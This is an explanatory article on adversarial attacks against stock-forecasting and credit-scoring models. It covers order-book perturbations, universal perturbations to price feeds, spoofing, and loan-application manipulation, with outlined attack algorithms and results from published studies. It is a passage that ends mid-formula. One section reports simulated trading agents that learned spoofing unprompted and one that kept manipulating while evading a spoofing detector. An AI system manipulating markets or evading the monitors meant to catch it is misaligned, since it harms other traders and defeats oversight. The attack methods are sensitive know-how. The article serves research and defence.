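# Adversarial manipulation of stock-prediction and credit-risk models through small changes to financial data

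## What are these attacks, and how do forecasting and credit models use data?

Banks, funds and trading firms use statistical models to forecast prices and to estimate which borrowers will repay. These models take in numbers or text and return a forecast or a risk score, and in some firms a program acts on that output before anyone has looked at it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. Computer scientists first studied these perturbations mainly in image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see can make a model mislabel a photograph. Researchers have since tried them on share prices, order data and loan applications. A wrong forecast may lead a trading firm to buy or sell at a bad price, and a wrong risk score may get a loan approved or make it cheaper.

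### From market data to an order

An algorithmic trading system is software that forecasts prices, decides what to buy or sell, and places the orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The system cleans the incoming data, a forecasting model (which traders call the alpha model) predicts a price or its direction, and an execution unit turns the prediction into a transaction under the firm's risk rules. Because the execution unit mostly follows fixed rules, someone who controls the forecast can largely control the trade.

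Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, built a simple price-forecasting model using data from the order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders with prices and numbers of shares. A hundred times a second, they averaged the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighting each price by the number of shares waiting there. This turned one minute of trading into a series of 6,000 numbers. From that series, the model predicted whether the price ten seconds later would have risen past one threshold, fallen past another, or stayed between the two. A basic trading program buys on a predicted rise, sells on a predicted fall, and otherwise waits.

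These models were right about Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares 34 to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. A model with so small an edge probably often assigns similar probabilities to the three outcomes. When it does, a small change to the input data can change which probability is highest.

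Other forecasting models use different data. According to a survey that Nehemya and colleagues cite, more than 80% use technical indicators, which analysts calculate from past prices and volumes. Others use fundamental indicators such as balance sheets and economic reports. Some systems also use headlines and posts. These include trading agents, which are large language models that read market data and text and issue buy, sell or hold decisions.

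### From an application to a loan

A lender's system takes income, debts, employment and the amount requested from the application form, and usually adds the applicant's credit bureau record. The model uses these data to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a stated time. Many lenders express the result as a credit score, which ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The lender then applies a cut-off. If the cut-off is a 5% probability of default, an applicant at 4.9% gets the loan, while one at 5.1% is refused or sent for manual review. Lenders often use the estimate to set the interest rate too, because the interest has to cover expected losses.

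Most banks still involve people in credit decisions. In the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of its supervisors' meetings with 13 large banks, the banks reported that their AI credit models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, some of which they automate. In some cases, the only human involvement is explaining the decision to a customer who asks.

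### How widely firms use such models

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, published their latest survey in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators caution that the samples differ. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, no more than 9% expected to have AI agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. That question was about agents, so it doesn't measure how many firms trade on older kinds of forecasting model.

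The best count of AI uses in European Union trading comes from *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a report by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). It covers 836 uses of AI, running or in development, that firms reported in the third quarter of 2025. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second. Of the firms surveyed, 45% reported no AI. The survey was voluntary, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. The counts are probably too low for that reason, and because a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer and only eight came from the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest high-speed trading firms. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA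 Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, but many trading algorithms follow fixed rules and contain no learned model.

More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech Machado (2026) gave at an industry conference on behalf of the ECB. Far fewer use it to score borrowers. Ten of the 13 workshop banks did, and the ECB appears to put those ten at about 67% of all large banks with such a system in operation. That would make the total about 15, compared with the 110 large banks that filed data for 2024, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). The workshop banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants by a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

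Such counts may leave out logistic regression, a much older formula for turning an applicant's details into a probability. Singh and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, and the consultancy iason, summarising a later ECB opinion, mentions its "established use in banking risk management". A lender counted as not using AI for credit decisions can therefore still have a model whose output shifts with small changes to the data.

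### Kinds of attack

Evasion means altering the data that a finished model reads, as a loan applicant attempts to do by misstating their income. Attackers can also try to alter the data a firm uses to train the model, which is called poisoning. For example, a group might slip doctored loan histories into a lender's files before the next training run. None of the ECB's 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a poisoned record there has no effect until the bank retrains the model.

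In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, such as the weight it gives to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and commonly builds a substitute model, then designs a perturbation to fool it. This method relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation built against one model also fools another. A universal perturbation is a fixed change, prepared in advance, that fools a model on many new inputs.

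Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's definition of success, and these definitions differ a good deal. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, count the loan records that the model puts in a different class after the change. Nehemya and colleagues count every input that ends up in the class the attacker wanted, including those the model would have put there anyway. If the model predicts rises and falls about equally often, an attack that changed nothing would score about 50% on that measure.

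### Why small changes suffice

Logistic regression shows the mechanism with simple arithmetic. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default:

log-odds of repayment = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is a constant, each x is a feature such as income or debt, and each w is that feature's weight. The features are standardised, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average applicant.

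Suppose the weights, ignoring their signs, sum to 4. An attacker shifts every feature by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 times the size of its weight, so together they add 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the log-odds. An applicant with a 45% predicted chance of repayment has log-odds of about −0.2. The shifts raise this to +0.2, which is a 55% chance. With a cut-off at 50%, a refusal becomes an approval, though no single field has changed much. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, for example, the change to income is £2,000.

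Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. Suppose a model has 20 features, each with a weight of magnitude 0.2, and a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.1. The total shift then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.2 × √20, or about 0.09, which would move the applicant from 45% to about 47% or 43%. The chance that all 20 shifts go in the direction the attacker wants is about one in a million. A model can thus be robust to typing errors and rounding but still vulnerable to a deliberate change of the same size. The gap widens with more features. If the same total weight is spread over 100 features, the typical random effect falls to 0.04, while the worst case stays at 0.4.

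The attacker in this example needs only the sign of each weight and can guess many of them, since higher income helps an applicant and missed payments hurt. But the example assumes the attacker can alter every field. An applicant who can alter only fields that carry half the total weight gains 0.2, just about enough to reach 50%. The effect also depends on distance from the cut-off, and the full shift of 0.4 takes someone at 20% only to 27%. A strong applicant may get a cheaper loan, because the same shift lowers a default probability of 5% to 3.4%.

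Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their inputs. An attacker with access to such a network can compute how steeply the output responds to each input and shift each one accordingly. A decision tree's output stays flat until an input crosses one of the tree's thresholds, then jumps. The attacker has to search for the nearest threshold that moves the output in the desired direction, because there is no slope to follow.

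### How financial data differ from images

An attacker usually has the image in hand when targeting an image classifier, but a trading system uses prices that do not exist yet, and those prices will have changed by the time a tailored perturbation is ready. Both trading studies therefore use universal perturbations. Nehemya and colleagues prepared theirs from three days of trading and tested it on prices from the following six weeks. If the attacker works by placing orders, other traders may also fill them, which changes the data the attack relies on. A loan applicant has neither problem, because applicants write much of the input themselves and can take their time.

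Financial fields must also be consistent with one another, whereas a pixel can take any permitted brightness regardless of its neighbours. In a price record, the closing price for a minute cannot exceed the high for that minute, and on a loan form the debt-to-income ratio must match the stated debt and income. These rules are called feature constraints, and a perturbation that breaks one may fail a simple validity check before it reaches the model.

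Researchers measure "too small to notice" in different ways. Image researchers mostly use a mathematical distance between the original and the altered picture, though this is an imperfect guide to what people see. Goldblum and colleagues measure an attack on the order book by its cost to the attacker, the capital the orders would require, and the number of shares they add relative to the book. These measures can differ widely, since an order that nobody fills may cost nothing but still require a lot of capital. Ballet and colleagues consider what a loan officer would check, so they count a change to an important field such as income more heavily than a change to a minor one (their example is the number of pets). Their alterations were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, a method from image research, when measured by unweighted distance, but smaller on all four credit datasets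 when measured by weighted distance. A perturbation described as "small" in one study may therefore not be small by another study's measure.

### Who can alter what

Few attackers can change a model's input directly. Most have one point of access, which determines what they can change and who else receives the altered data.

| Who | What they can alter | Route to the model | Who else receives it |
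|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Order book | Orders sent to the exchange | Everyone who takes the exchange's data |
| Intruder | Price feed | Break-in on the link to one firm | Nobody outside that firm |
| Broker, dishonest or hacked | Price feed | Data the broker sends out | The broker's other clients |
| Writer | News and posts | Sites and services that trading software reads | The public |
| Company | Its own filings | Official disclosure | The public |
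| Loan applicant | Application form | Submission to the lender | Usually nobody |

A false headline can mislead many systems at once, but many people also see it and may recognize that it is false. Altering the data feed to a single firm has a smaller effect, but fewer people see the false data.

People often confuse three acts that call for different responses. One is falsifying a record, such as when an intruder changes a price on its way to a trading firm or a loan applicant invents a salary. The correct figure still exists elsewhere, so checking the record against a second price feed or a payslip can expose the falsehood.

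A trader can also change the market itself so that accurate data misleads. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to fake supply or demand. The exchange reports these orders correctly, and other traders can fill them until they are cancelled. Checking the data against its source reveals no error, because the deception lies in the trader's intent. The United States outlawed spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing orders as naive, hand-made adversarial perturbations.

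Changing one's real circumstances is a different case. An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying will often get a better score based on a true record. If the lower debt makes repayment more likely, the better score reflects a real improvement. But if the applicant paid off the card with money borrowed from a relative who will want it back next month, the score will be too high even though every field on the form may be accurate.

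## How can a trader's own orders mislead a price forecast?

A trader can alter the data that other firms' models use without breaking into any computer system. The exchange adds each new order to the order book, so a model that forecasts prices from the book uses the trader's orders along with everyone else's.

### How an order changes the input

Suppose that buyers bid for 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.02. The size-weighted average price multiplies each price by the number of shares waiting there, adds the results, and divides by the total number of shares:

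(1,000 × 9.00 + 1,000 × 9.02) / 2,000 = $9.010

A trader now offers another 500 shares at $9.02:

(1,000 × 9.00 + 1,500 × 9.02) / 2,500 = $9.012

The average has risen by a fifth of a cent, although no one has traded and the best prices haven't changed. The sell order raises the model's input because it adds weight to the higher of the two prices, even though more shares for sale would normally suggest a lower price. A buy order for 500 shares at $9.00 would lower the average to $9.008.

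Other models use the order-book imbalance, which is the number of shares bid for minus the number offered, divided by the total. In the example, the extra sell order lowers the imbalance from 0 to −0.2, which traders usually take as a sign that the price will fall. The same order can thus push two models' inputs in opposite directions, so an attacker has to know or guess which measure the target model uses.

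In the models that Goldblum and colleagues built, the size-weighted average is both the input and the quantity to be forecast, ten seconds ahead.

### An attack with full knowledge

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq data from September and October 2019. They took the first hour of each trading day, with 16 days for training and four for testing. For each of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, they trained three models: a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs much as logistic regression does; a multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network; and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series in order and retains information from earlier steps.

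The simulated attacker can add whole shares at any of the ten best prices on either side of the order book, but can't change a price or remove other people's orders. An order stays in the book after it arrives, so the simulation includes it in every later snapshot that shows its price, until the historical record shows a trade at that price. The simulation then counts the order as filled and removes it. A single order can therefore change thousands of the model's 6,000 input values.

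The attack software calculates how strongly each possible order would increase the model's error, adjusts the orders accordingly, and repeats this up to 200 times. It stops when the forecast is wrong or when the orders would require more than $100,000 if other traders filled them all. As a control, the researchers placed orders at random, with a budget of over $2 million.

| Share | Model | Accuracy before | With random orders | With the attack | Average capital | Added shares as part of the book |
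|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Perceptron | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | Perceptron | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
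| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | Perceptron | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

For Ford stock, the attack made about 80% of the perceptron's correct forecasts wrong, compared with 52% for the linear model and 40% for the LSTM. The perceptron was the most accurate model on both Ford and General Electric, and the easiest to attack. The orders cost the attacker less than $1 on average, before fees, because few trades happen within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell.

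Random orders lowered the models' accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to random noise. But the models were only a few points better than guessing to begin with, and random orders reduced the accuracy of the perceptron on Ford and the LSTM on General Electric to about 33%, which is no better than guessing. The budget for random orders, however, was more than 80 times what the attack on the Ford perceptron used.

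Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford because its shares cost more. Nvidia traded at around $180 and Ford at around $9, so $100,000 bought about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 550 of Nvidia. Nvidia also had roughly a fifth of the trading volume, so each added share moved the average in a coarser step. The software calculates fractional orders and rounds them to whole shares, and with so few shares the rounding spoiled the pattern. Goldblum and colleagues infer that expensive shares with low volume are harder to attack, at least when the model uses this average. But some of the difficulty may come from the method, and software that searched directly over whole shares might do better.

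### A schedule prepared in advance

No one could carry out this first attack in a live market. The software is given the direction of the coming price move, uses data from the end of the minute to choose orders for its beginning, and has a copy of the target model.

In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used universal perturbations. Each was a fixed schedule of how many shares to add, how far from the best price, and when. The researchers chose the forecast they wanted, such as a fall, and adjusted the schedule until it tended to produce that forecast on past trading. They then applied it unchanged to later days, and also to models other than the one they had prepared it on. The results they give are for Ford, with a penalty that kept the added shares to about 1% of the book:

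| Model attacked | Success of the schedule prepared on the linear model | Success of the schedule prepared on the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Perceptron | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The LSTM was the easiest model to fool in this experiment, although it had seemed fairly resistant in the first. It probably only seemed resistant because the attack software follows the slope of the model's error, which seems to have been a poor guide for the LSTM.

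These success rates count only minutes that the model had classified correctly and that weren't already in the attacker's chosen class. An attempt succeeded if the model then switched to the chosen class. The LSTM was right about 36% of the time, so if its correct forecasts were split evenly among the three classes, about 24% of all minutes would qualify. The best rate, 40.5%, would then be about 10% of all minutes. Goldblum and colleagues don't report how the orders affected the other minutes, including the many that the model had already misclassified. They also give no random-order control for this experiment, so the linear model's 10 to 12% success rate is hard to interpret.

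The software's orders resemble spoofing, though no one programmed it to imitate the practice. In one example from the first attack, the orders clustered at the outer edges of the book, away from the best prices, where they were less likely to trade. The universal schedules alternated between the two sides, so a schedule meant to produce a forecast of a fall placed sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as faking downward momentum, but another explanation they offer fits the arithmetic better. Sell orders raise the average, so the schedule creates a dip followed by a rise, and the model predicts that the average will fall back.

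### How far the result carries over to real markets

The models were weak even without an attack, and perhaps weaker than reported. Goldblum and colleagues drew 10,000 test minutes from four hours of trading, so most of them overlap. Their standard error of about 0.5 percentage points is correct only if the minutes are independent. Four hours contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. With an error that large, the linear models' lead over guessing, 1.3 points on Ford and 0.8 on Nvidia, could be luck.

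The damage from the first attack is much too large to be due to chance. But models with such a small edge are easy to push into wrong predictions, and a firm would have little reason to trade on them. It is unclear whether a profitable model with more inputs would be as fragile. The experiment also doesn't estimate how much the wrong predictions would cost the firm or earn the attacker.

The simulation's other weakness is that it replays recorded orders unchanged, so no one reacts to the attacker's orders. In a live market, other programs would see those orders within milliseconds and might fill them, cancel their own, or place new ones ahead of them. Any of these responses would change the average that the attacker is trying to control.

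### Markets in which other traders react

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a market in which some traders respond to the orders they see. It builds on an earlier model by Wang and Wellman. Either 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security. Some ignore the order book and set their prices from their own estimate of the security's value. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid or offer at each price is to succeed, then pick the price with the best expected gain. A spoofer keeps a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid moves.

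The spoofer's order raised prices in every condition that Wang and colleagues tested, and raised them more in the smaller market. In that market, the learning traders together lost 184 units of value on average, while the traders who ignored the order book gained 19. The maximum possible gain from trade was about 18,400. A spoofer who bought one unit, pushed up the price and then sold earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without spoofing. In the larger market, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3.

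These effects are modest for such a large order. The spoofer's 200 units were about 17 times the average number waiting on one side of the book in the smaller market, and about seven times in the larger one. The spoofer also took no risk, because the simulation let it cancel before anyone could reach its order. Small orders can evidently change a forecast in a replay of old data, but Wang and colleagues' results don't show that they would move a market that responds to them.

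When the simulated traders could change strategy in response to the spoofing, fewer of them learned from the order book. In most conditions some still did, which left the market open to spoofing. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to others, in liquid markets, where many orders are waiting and traders can easily buy and sell large amounts.

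### Orders that could spoof a cryptocurrency market

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a small neural network on a million real orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict price moves over the next second. They added hypothetical orders to the network's input. A large buy order near the best price raised the predicted price and a large sell order generally lowered it, the opposite of their effect on the size-weighted average. The effect was strongest for orders of $50,000 or more placed within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. Large bitcoin orders also shifted the forecast for ether, another cryptocurrency.

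Fabre and Challet next considered each actual order from a spoofer's point of view. A spoofer who wants to sell $100 worth of bitcoin can place a large buy order to make the sale more likely, but the buy order might also trade and cause a loss. They used the network's predictions to calculate whether the large order would be profitable on average after fees. From 4 to 7 December 2024, traders placed 8.6 million bitcoin orders of $4,500 or more, and 31% of them passed this test, compared with 7% of orders of all sizes.

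The 31% is an estimate of the share of large orders that could have served a spoofer, and some traders surely placed theirs for honest reasons. Market makers, for example, earn money by offering both to buy and to sell, and often post orders at several prices at once. The data contain no trader identities, so Fabre and Challet couldn't check whether the same person had an order waiting on the other side. They found that the flagged large orders were bigger than the others and further from the best price, on average 0.07% away compared with 0.04%.

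In the second after a flagged large order appeared, the price moved in the order's direction by an average of 0.0015%, compared with 0.0005% for other large orders. On a bitcoin worth $100,000, that is $1.50 compared with 50 cents. The order may not have caused the move, since traders tend to buy when they expect the price to rise.

### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

A trading program might also arrive at manipulation simply by trying to make money, whereas in all the examples so far a person designed the deception or told software to find one. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who used their own valuations, ten fast traders who forecast prices from the order book, and one learning agent. The agent's reward was its trading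 profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

When the agent could only buy, sell or wait, it made about $400 a day. Byrd then let it place buy orders slightly below the market price and cancel or renew them. Its average profit rose to as much as $121,000 a day, depending on the size of these orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, a detector Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing scored the new behaviour at 0.755 and the earlier behaviour at almost 0.

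The agent gained very little of what the misled traders lost. In the most profitable setting, the ten traders who read the order book together lost about $5 million a day, calculated from Byrd's per-trader averages, and the agent took $121,000 of it. Almost all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who weren't using the book, presumably because they could trade with the misled traders at good prices.

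Byrd also used the detector to steer the agent away from anything resembling spoofing. The detector's rating fell to 0.043, but the agent still made $22,000 a day. The ten book readers lost about $770,000 between them, compared with $14,000 when the agent had no means of spoofing. The agent may have found a form of manipulation that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that this method can prevent only behaviour that the detector can identify.

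Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that the problem doesn't depend on which learning algorithm is used. In their mathematical model, each action is innocent on its own, and manipulation arises only when the algorithm puts the actions in a certain order. They believe conditions on Nasdaq favor this. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, describes another simulation in which a program learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. It concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". However, both of its examples of agents learning to spoof come from simulated markets, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens on real exchanges.

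Two studies from July 2026 examine manipulation through actual trades that are large enough to move the price. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates one institution and 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices rise. A small neural network made the institution's decisions, and the researchers repeatedly varied its settings and kept those that gave the highest final return. The institution ended up repeating a cycle in which it bought for about 26 days, pushed up the price by buying and selling at the same time for 38 days, and then sold over about 130 days. It gained 37.7% on average over 2,000 trading days, or roughly 4% a year.

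In a simplified version of the model, the cycles depended on the assumption that prices move with the square root of net demand. They disappeared when Zhou and colleagues made the price move in direct proportion to demand. They continued when the herding was removed, so they did not require a herd to exploit. The institution was also very large, holding about 15% of all shares at its peak.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a formula instead of other traders to set the price. In this formula, as in Zhou and colleagues', a trade four times as large moves the price by less than four times as much. Under a square-root rule, for instance, four purchases of 100 shares would raise the price by 4 × √100 = 40 units, while one sale of 400 shares would lower it by only √400 = 20. A trader can therefore gain by buying gradually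 and selling all at once. The learning agent did this, buying in each of 20 steps and selling everything in the last. After 500 practice rounds, it made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm. A rival method that was given the correct formula, but had to estimate its parameters from 500 simulated past trades, lost money on average.

"Discover" may be too strong a word, because the reward at each step grew with the amount bought, minus a penalty for large trades, and the rules forced the agent to sell whatever it held at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues link the buying to the reward, and when they reversed the reward's sign, the agent sold first. The profit also depended on calm prices. Of the three levels of volatility they tested, they derived only the highest from real data, on Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, neither the agent nor a strategy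 calculated with full knowledge of the formula made a significant profit.

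## How can small errors in a price feed change what a model predicts?

Unlike manipulating a market through orders, altering prices on their way to a trading firm ties up no capital, and other traders can't react to the false prices if they reach only that firm. But the attacker needs access to the data, either on the link to the firm or at the broker. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry review in which 64% of trading applications used unencrypted connections for logins and trading data. The review covered popular desktop, mobile and web products, and a professional firm's links are probably better protected.

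The false prices also have to look ordinary. Software bugs and mistaken orders regularly put wrong prices into fast data feeds, and some trading systems discard abrupt jumps before they reach the model. A change of a few cents is more likely to get through.

### A pattern that works on future prices

The models that Nehemya and colleagues attacked take 25 one-minute records of a share's prices and trading volume, and predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. A preprocessing step divides the 25 minutes into five equal groups. For each group, it calculates the change in average price since the previous group, how widely the price varied, and the slope of the closing prices. The model receives these 15 values plus the minute and the hour, for a total of 17 numbers.

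Adding the same amount to every price would barely affect numbers that measure differences between prices, such as the slope, but an uneven change can affect them much more. Suppose a $100 share hasn't moved for five minutes, and an attacker adds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cents to its five one-minute closing prices. This raises the prices by an average of only 2 cents, or 0.02%, but changes their slope from zero to one cent a minute.

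The universal perturbation is a fixed pattern of changes to a 25-minute input. When preparing it, the attacker doesn't know what the model will later predict, and a pattern that turns falls into rises might turn some rises into falls. Nehemya and colleagues therefore prepared each pattern on past inputs that included both outcomes equally. If f is the model, x an input and v the pattern, the aim is to make f(x + v) = "rise" for as many inputs as possible while keeping v small:

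‖v‖₂ ≤ ε

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ε is a limit that the attacker sets. The attacker also sets a required share of "rise" predictions, and the software then works as follows:

1. It starts with a pattern of zeros and divides the past inputs into batches.
2. It adds the current pattern to a batch. If too few of the inputs come out as "rise", it looks for the smallest extra change that would bring the batch up to the required share, moving in small steps in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to predict a rise.
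3. It adds this extra change to the pattern, and scales the pattern back if it exceeds the size limit.
4. It continues through the batches until the pattern reaches the required share on all the past inputs together. If it hasn't done so after a set number of rounds, the attacker has to allow a larger pattern or settle for a lower share.

Nehemya and colleagues used 120 past inputs to prepare each pattern. They attacked three types of neural network: a plain one with five hidden layers, a convolutional one, which detects short patterns along the series, and a recurrent one built from LSTM layers. On unaltered test data, the models predicted the direction correctly 66 to 68% of the time. They beat guessing by a much wider margin than the order-book models did, but Nehemya and colleagues didn't simulate trading, so it is unclear how much money the forecasts would have made after costs.

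### What "over 90%" means

Across five well-known shares, the patterns made the models predict a rise for more than 92% of inputs on average. In a second test, Nehemya and colleagues compared shares at three price levels, with five shares in each group:

| Average share price | Average change to the closing price | "Rise" predictions under attack | Predictions changed by the attack | Predictions changed by random noise of the same size |
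|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

Half of the test inputs came before real rises and half before real falls. A model that is right two-thirds of the time on both kinds would label 67 of 100 rises and 33 of 100 falls as "rise", or 50% of the total. The attack therefore raised the share of "rise" predictions from about 50% to about 92%, changing roughly 84 of every 100 predictions that would otherwise have been "fall". A model that almost always predicts a rise is right only about half the time on such data, so the firm's forecasts would lose nearly all their value.

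The last two columns must count predictions that changed, because the models already get about a third of unaltered inputs wrong, which is more than the figures for random noise. Nehemya and colleagues instead describe the columns as the share of inputs that the model misclassified. If the columns count changed predictions, random errors of about 0.02% change roughly one forecast in six. These changes seem to go in both directions about equally, since the overall share of "rise" predictions moved by no more than 2%. Nehemya and colleagues conclude from that small shift that random noise doesn't affect the models' predictions. Nearly all the attack's changes go the same way, which is its advantage over an ordinary data error.

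The patterns lost some of their effect over the six weeks of testing. They were least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. Nehemya and colleagues had prepared them using data from three ordinary days in early January, and a pattern of a few cents may not be enough to hide a steep fall.

### Other models and a moving window

A real attacker would rarely know the model's internals, so Nehemya and colleagues also tested whether a pattern prepared on one type of network would work on the other two. On IBM and Apple shares, it made them predict a rise for 93 to 95% of inputs, about the same rate as in attacks with full knowledge of the model.

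However, the three networks were trained on the same data and received the same 17 numbers from the same preprocessing code, and Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code explains much of the transfer. If a slope leads one network to predict a rise, it will probably have the same effect on another network trained on the same slopes. The experiment doesn't test whether a pattern would transfer to a rival firm's model, which might use different inputs and forecast an hour or a day ahead. The result applies best to traders who use the same open-source software.

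Live data would create another problem for the attacker. The fixed pattern applies a different change at each position in the 25-minute window, but each price moves back one position every minute as new prices arrive. An intruder who alters each price once as it passes can therefore line the pattern up with only one window in 25. If the trading system downloads all 25 minutes again for every forecast, the intruder could alter the whole window each time, but the same minute would then have a different price in successive downloads. Nehemya and colleagues tested separate samples, so this conflict didn't arise.

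*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) identifies a general weakness in earlier attacks on forecasts. They use a method from image research that perturbs each input independently. This works for photographs, which don't overlap, but successive inputs to a forecasting model share most of their data.

### Attacks on forecasts that give probabilities

Some models forecast a range of possible prices and their probabilities. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked an LSTM that reads 241 daily closing prices and forecasts the next ten days. For each day, the network outputs the average and standard deviation of a price distribution. The software draws a random price from that distribution, feeds it back to the network as if it were a real price, and forecasts the next day.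 It repeats the ten-day forecast thousands of times and averages the results.

The randomness makes the model harder to attack. To find the best change, the attacker has to know how the final average responds to each input price, but that average comes from thousands of random paths. Dang-Nhu and colleagues solved this by writing each simulated price as

price = average + noise × standard deviation

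and drawing the noise separately from the network's calculations. With the noise held fixed, every path becomes an ordinary formula, and the software can calculate how a change in any past price would alter it. An alternative method, which doesn't look inside the individual paths, needed larger changes for the same effect.

The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared percentage changes in the prices. A size of 0.016 can mean a 1.6% change to one price, a 0.51% change to ten, or a change of about 0.1% to all 241. The test strategy bought the ten shares with the highest forecast returns and sold short the ten with the lowest (borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Without an attack, it gained almost 1% on average over ten days. A perturbation of size 0.016 was enough to turn that gain into a loss.

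This attacker had advantages no real attacker would have. The software had full access to the model, made small changes to the data for every share, and pushed each forecast toward the opposite of the share's actual return over the next ten days. Someone who knew those returns could trade on them without attacking the model. A more realistic attacker could try to reverse the model's own forecasts, which would do less damage because those forecasts are often wrong already.

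Daily prices are also easy to check. If an attacker spreads the change over most of a year, the firm will already have stored nearly all of the altered prices, and anyone can look them up. Changing only the latest price is more practical, but the permitted change to that price must then be larger for the total change to have the same measured size.

### Attacks on the trend of a forecast

An attack that makes a forecast as wrong as possible may not help the attacker. If the model predicts a price $3 too high on each of the next 20 days, the forecast still has the same trend, and a trader who buys on rising trends will act as before. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, therefore designed two attacks on the slope of the forecast and aimed them at N-HiTS, a neural network that combines forecasts made at several time scales. Luszczynski trained the network on ten years of daily prices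 for 360 large American companies to forecast the next 20 days from the previous 100 days of data.

The attacker chooses a direction t, which is 1 for a rising forecast, −1 for a falling one and 0 for a flat one. The software then changes the input prices to make the following loss as small as possible, where m is the slope of the forecast and c and d are positive constants:

loss = c × e^(−t × d × m) for a rising or falling forecast

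loss = c × m² for a flat forecast

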